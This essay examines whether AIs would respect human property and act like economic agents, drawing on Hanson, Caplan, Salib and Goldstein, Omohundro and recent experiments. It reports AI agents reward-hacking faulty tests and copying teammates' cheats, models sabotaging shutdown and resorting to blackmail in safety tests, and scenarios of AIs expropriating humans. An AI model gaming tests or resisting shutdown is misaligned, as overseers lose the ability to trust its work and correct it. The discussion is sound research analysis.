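Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would fear for their own property and stop working and investing. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. By his figures,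 industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) objected to him that Alaskans are much like other Americans and produce things. If humans produce nothing, AIs could adopt a rule that takes property only from those who produce nothing, and productive AIs would have no reason to worry. The same objection applies to the Russian example, since the Bolsheviks, during a civil war, took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories.

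Assadi replied that every AI may become obsolete one day. Suppose there are weak, medium and strong AIs, and the weak ones are still useful. They know that better models will eventually replace them and that they will then be living on their savings, as humans are. A rule that lets others rob the useless would therefore be bad for them too. This argument is better than Hanson's comparison with human retirees. In *The Age of Em* he concedes that young people expect to retire while ems don't expect to become human, though he adds that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

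Assadi himself then raised the possible objection that AIs might keep upgrading and never become obsolete. He asked why humans couldn't upgrade too, perhaps as emulations, but Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because people can design them for it. They also discussed a case in which the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. Assadi thought the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan answered that the strong AIs could kill them and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi said the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers first. He added that there will probably always be demand for small, cheap models to do simple jobs.

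Assadi's argument works best if progress has no visible end. If the AIs could see that one generation would be the last, that generation would have nothing to fear from robbing its predecessors. The generation before it would expect to lose its savings however it treated humans, so it would have less reason not to rob them, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation. Filan suggested that progress might eventually run out, though he thought this a distant possibility. Assadi replied that changes in society or fashion could still make a perfectly efficient AI obsolete.

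He names three other rules that AIs might settle on: property for a single superintelligence, property only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, and property only for AIs. The first would follow from a local foom, in which case his argument fails completely. He gives a 5–10% chance to an explosion in which AI software rapidly improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. He answers the second by noting that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But the man is protected by a government stronger than either, and humans might have no such protection. He questions the third by asking why AIs would unite against humans when they could just as well form coalitions that include both. He thinks the surest way to unite them would be to give them no rights.

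The historical evidence is mixed. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s, and Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. But white settlers did not conclude that the government would take their farms next, because they knew which group it was robbing. Yudkowsky expects AIs to make the same distinction. I would call this the best historical evidence for his view, except that the distinction owed much to the two groups having separate laws. In Tasmania, which Assadi considers the clearest case of expropriation that benefited the people who did it, the British met a society with a huge technological disadvantage and no authorities to negotiate with. Both cases support Hanson's advice to mix humans and AIs, and their institutions, early.

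### Caplan's forty per cent

Caplan accepted the comparison with retirees for the sake of argument and attacked it with arithmetic. Ems live through millennia in one human year. Writing on Econlib, he supposed that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the chance per human year is around 40%. He didn't state the number of generations, but it must be about 100:

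1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The 0.5% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.05% per generation, the yearly risk is about 5%. The calculation also assumes that every generation faces the same risk, whereas a legal order that has lasted fifty generations may be safer than a new one. Still, Caplan is right that speed matters. People who call a property system stable usually mean that it lasts for a few human lifetimes, but Hanson needs it to last through dozens of em lifetimes within a single year.

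Hanson replied that Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for "don't worry". He could offer few guarantees, and could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the em era might last. In his rejoinder, also on Econlib, Caplan asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's reply hadn't dealt with that. (Caplan himself wasn't worried, because he expected employers to select docile ems.)

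They debated again at the Soho Forum in October 2016. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had eventually admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant to say "at most, not at least", and wasn't sure what he had actually said. The 30% is therefore best read as an upper limit, though still a high one for someone who thinks ems have a strong selfish reason to leave humans alone.

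Hanson has remained sceptical of fears specific to AI. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that research on principals and agents doesn't show agency problems getting worse when agents are smarter. He added that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and that he didn't see why AI would do so more than others. His own growth model suggests one reason, since wages in it can fall below what a human needs to survive. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) calls many fears of AI "either unfounded or overblown" and attributes people's readiness to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change. He may be right about people's motives, but that doesn't tell us how AIs would treat a group that had nothing to sell.

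### Legal rights as a way to make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, try to avoid that situation by keeping humans and AIs trading. They start from present law, which treats an AI as its maker's property. A company will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side expects the other to attack, so each does best by attacking first.

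They think a promise not to switch AIs off wouldn't solve the problem. Humans would lose about as much by keeping the promise as AIs would gain, so AIs would expect humans to break it. Humans who expected AIs to become stronger would also have a reason to attack early. A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue.

Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already do. They illustrate the value of contracts with a sale that has the same payoffs as the game above. If either side can sue, a breach leaves each with 2, while an honest sale gives each 3. Humans might sell an AI computing time in return for a cancer cure. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and each deal makes both sides a little richer. Over time, the trade becomes worth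 more than anything either side could seize in a war.

This argument doesn't depend on Hanson's further premise, because an AI that attacks humans loses its trade with them. But it works only if humans have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would do little good "if human comparative advantage runs out". They expect that advantage to last longer than most people think. Even if AIs do everything better, their time may be too valuable to spend on some tasks, which leaves those tasks to people.

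That shows some trade would continue, but not that it would be worth much. An AI that saved a few cents by hiring a human would weigh this against the value of all the land and power stations humans own. Assadi's version avoids the problem by assuming AIs don't want human labour at all, but then his argument needs Hanson's premise again.

Rights could also give AIs the money to prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that even if an attack would succeed, what matters is whether AIs would gain more from it than from continued trade. They would also make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous. They would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, since many copies of one AI might act together against humans. This seems sensible, but cheap copying drives growth in Hanson's economy, so the safer economy would probably grow much more slowly.

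Even the right payoffs don't guarantee peace. In Salib and Goldstein's final model, cooperation and mutual attack are both stable, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would itself signal peaceful intentions. In episode 44 of Filan's podcast AXRP, Salib agreed that the original dilemma disappears if an AI is so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans. Only the value of future trade could then restrain it.

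Filan has asked both Salib and Assadi why anyone would pay to build an AI that can keep its own wages. In the later interview, Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings voluntarily, or could own a share in them. Filan replied that if companies can train AIs to give their money away, they can presumably train them not to rob people, so property rights add little. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks later ones will drift away from human values, and he wants the legal system in place before they do. By then human labour may be worth nothing to the AIs, so the plan relies on their fear for their own property when humans have the least other protection.

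## Do AI systems behave like the agents in economic models?

Hanson spent only a few lines on whether AIs would choose as economic agents do, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Steve Omohundro had already argued it at length. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he predicted that classical economic theory would describe AIs much better than it describes people. Omohundro ran a company that was trying to build this kind of AI. He made the case to other researchers in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in February 2008.

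### Why an inconsistent machine might become consistent

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of an AI that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If the AI will pay a dollar for each move it likes, a dealer can charge it three dollars to go from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. The AI is then back where it started and will pay for the same trip again.

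Competitors who profit from such loops put pressure on an agent to get rid of them, and so does evolution. But both correct only the mistakes that actually come up. Omohundro remembered a bird that took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Its ancestors had never met a shiny bumper. A self-improving AI, he argued, would search its own design for every such weakness, including those nobody had exploited yet, and remove the ones that were cheap enough to remove. It would end up choosing whichever action a has the highest expected utility:

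EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, Cr(s) is how likely the AI thinks that state is, and U(a, s) is how much it values the result of taking action a in that state.

An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will behave as if it followed this formula. The travel loop breaks only one of them, transitivity, so Omohundro's argument also needs a way to exploit agents that break the other three. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found a way to exploit agents that break continuity, the axiom that a small enough risk of something bad is worth taking for something better. An AI that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome whether the chance is 10% or one in a billion. This is odd, but each payment reduces the AI's risk, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss.

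In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues against completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She could then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, swap the album for the egg alone, and lose the dollar. But she can prevent this by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule never forces her to act against her preferences, so the threat of exploitation gives her no reason to complete them. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness still works if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

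The researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A program that types random letters maximises the function that awards a point for each letter it happens to type. The mathematics therefore predicts very little until someone shows that an AI cares about results in the world, such as where it is or how much money it has. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but suggests that it misses a connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah.

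Training probably supplies much of what the theorem lacks. Developers reward models for results, and a model that goes in circles achieves fewer. But training is more like the bird's evolution than like a machine inspecting itself, so it should make models consistent in familiar situations and leave odd inconsistencies elsewhere.

In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe their field as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they call *machina economicus*.

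### How consistent are language models?

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested seven models with downloadable weights and five commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. They gave it each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. For the downloadable models, they could also read the internal score for each letter, which showed how strongly a model favoured its choice.

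All twelve scored a perfect 1 for preferring a portfolio that was plainly better on return and risk. Their scores for transitivity ran from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four of the models, so a dealer would find few loops to exploit. All of them disliked risk, and a simple formula described their choices fairly well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

V is the value of a portfolio, μ its expected return, σ its standard deviation, and β the model's risk aversion. Estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. At a β of about 0.0043, the formula gives equal value to a cautious portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%. Qwen should therefore choose the bold portfolio and Ministral the cautious one, so a client's savings could depend quite heavily on which model the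 adviser uses.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed things that ought not to matter. Most of them strongly favoured one position on the menu when both portfolios were identical. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. On a scale where 1 means the extra option makes no difference, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

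As Buchanan and Foster point out, the position effect does no harm when the options are identical. But a salesman who chooses the order and shows the menu once could use it to sway a model whenever two options were nearly as good as each other. The transitivity scores don't reflect this risk, because Buchanan and Foster showed each menu in both orders and combined the results to cancel the effect before scoring. The single-letter answers also measure something like a snap judgement, and a model that reasons before it buys might do better.

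These results help explain an earlier disagreement. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite several studies, including "Utility Engineering" by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in which language models chose much as textbook agents do, including over risk and time. But they also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who questioned whether models have stable or steerable preferences. Both findings can be true if a model ranks options in a fairly steady order but the strength of its preferences changes with the wording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) likewise describes such results as sensitive to the prompt, model, version and domain.

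### Trading, bargaining and copying

Choosing alone from a menu is easier than dealing with other agents. Hadfield and Koh review experiments since 2020 in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is similar evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017.

This looks like the cooperation in the previous section's repeated game, though some of it may be a mistake. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied trading algorithms in a noisy market. An algorithm that traded aggressively and had bad luck sometimes stopped trading that way, so it never learned that aggressive trading was profitable. When all the algorithms did this, they traded cautiously and profited as a cartel would.

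Experiments on language models gave mixed results. A 2024 study found that models bargained in a way close to what theory predicts, but a 2025 study found that some models got much better deals than others. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one.

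The newest evidence, on imitation, comes from Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to cheat the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test required.

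Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted a single cheater and removed the labels. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

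An economist could fit much of this into a standard model. An agent that wants its code accepted learns from the record that passing the tests is enough, and also how to pass them. Vaid found that telling agents how acceptance worked led 30 of 68 to cheat, even with no teammate to copy. Economists also have models of how people follow others who seem to know something.

But some results fit the economic model badly. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat cheated anyway. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, although the note didn't change which code would pass. In another experiment, a chat message from an honest teammate cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, much as people drop a rule when they see others break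 it with approval. The agents had no earnings at stake, so it's hard to say what a self-interested agent would have done.

The assumption that agents are separate is more of a problem than the assumption that they are self-interested. Hadfield and Koh note that mistakes by AI shoppers needn't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copying makes mistakes dependent on each other, and so does running thousands of agents on the same model. More than 16,000 of Vaid's agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so nearly all of them shared the same weaknesses. An economic model might be more accurate if it treated such a group as one large trader.

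Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. All 3,055 agents in the networks also followed the rule on their second problem, so the spread of cheating had limits. Still, Hanson's claim that robbing humans would endanger the law among AIs depends on AIs worrying about the thief when they see an unpunished theft, whereas many of Vaid's agents copied the cheating they saw. If theft spread from human victims to AI ones, the first robbery would endanger everyone, as Hanson supposes, but that danger would deter the first robber only if the robber foresaw it.

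### Why changing the labels may not be enough

Hadfield, an expert on law and AI, and Koh, an economist, reject the idea that economists could keep their models and simply relabel the humans in them as AIs. The idea is appealing because developers build AIs to optimise and economists assume that people do. But Hadfield and Koh say that the evidence is limited, AI models change quickly, and small differences between AIs and people can grow large when many agents interact.

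Their most important reason is that nobody can be sure what an AI is optimising. Someone might tell an agent to make $1 million on a shopping site in a few months, starting with $100,000. That leaves out nearly everything else the owner cares about, such as not defrauding the customers. Hadfield and Koh compare the instruction to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation that may arise. Human employees fill many of the gaps from shared norms, but an AI may fill them in ways nobody expects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

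AIs may also have options that people lack. If two programs can read each other's source code, each can commit to cooperating only with a program that will do the same, which lets them cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. An AI might choose what to forget, or change its own preferences to get a better bargain. Firms could also grow larger, because coordination problems and shirking help limit the size of human firms, and AI workers may suffer less from both. In one model that Hadfield and Koh discuss, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones as these problems ease. Such a shift would weaken Hanson's forecast, which relies on many competing owners, because the AIs that make the economy grow might also reduce the number of owners.

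### Principals and agents

Incomplete contracts are part of a larger problem that economists have studied for decades. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different aims and usually knows more about what is going on. Suppose an employer can see whether a project succeeds but not whether the worker took care over it. Taking care costs the worker 2 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the employer pays a bonus b for success, the worker will take care when

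0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 5

The employer pays 4 on average for effort that costs the worker only 2. Economists call the difference an agency rent, and it exists because the employer can't see how hard the worker is working.

A more capable worker might make this better or worse. If the worker succeeds 99% of the time with care and still 40% without it, the bonus can fall to about 3.4 and the rent to about 1.4. But if care still succeeds 80% of the time and a talented worker can succeed 60% of the time without it, the bonus has to be 10 and the rent is 6. This fits Hanson's point that researchers haven't found that smarter agents make the problem worse.

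The dispute is over whether this calculation should reassure anyone. It assumes that the employer knows everything the worker might do, that a project which looks successful really is, and that the worker can't run off with the business. Vaid's agents broke the second assumption by passing tests with code that didn't solve the problem. Hadfield and Koh mention safety tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. A bonus scheme covers such actions only if the employer has anticipated them, and a far more capable AI would presumably have many more available. Most of the models in the literature exclude what the critics fear, so the absence of a bad result is only weak evidence against those fears.

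Everyday experience gives Hanson's position some support. People routinely hire surgeons and lawyers whose work they can't judge, and most of them come to no harm. But those experts answer to courts, licensing boards and rivals who understand the work as well as they do. Hadfield and Koh suggest similar institutions for AIs. These include licences, and either a registered human who answers for each agent or legal personhood for the agents, with assets that a court could seize. Humans might also rely on some AIs to check others, provided the checkers don't collude with or copy the AIs they check. So the argument about agency depends largely on whether power stays divided, which was the original dispute about foom.

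### Consistency, competence and self-interest

*Homo economicus* is consistent, competent and self-interested, but an agent can have some of these properties without the others. The docile ems that Caplan imagined would be consistent and extremely competent but would want nothing for themselves.

Current language models are fairly consistent. They rank simple options in a steady order and rarely prefer A to B and B to C but C to A. However, irrelevant changes in presentation can affect how strongly they prefer one option to another, and a teammate's example can change whether some of them follow a rule. People have such weaknesses too, so this is roughly the degree of fit with economic models that Hanson claimed in 2008.

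Competence has changed the most. Hadfield and Koh cite tests of economic reasoning from 2024 in which the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. Those results are out of date. The agents in Vaid's experiments could write working code for hard problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 recognised a faulty test every time it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But a competent agent won't necessarily do what the principal wanted, and an agent needs some skill to cheat a test.

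There is much less evidence of self-interest. Omohundro's argument doesn't require it, since an agent that spends everything it has on world peace can be consistent. Buchanan and Foster also showed that a developer can easily change a model's apparent preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 towards two attitudes to risk, one close to neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. An agent trained this way pursues its owner's interests, or whatever goals the training happened to produce.

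The best evidence that AI systems do behave like economic agents is their resistance to being shut down. Omohundro predicted this in 2007, reasoning that a chess program can't win games after it is switched off. But a program that protects itself in order to play chess doesn't necessarily have a use for wages or savings. If an AI has no use for income, the threat of losing it, which keeps agents honest in the repeated game, can only influence the AI's owner.
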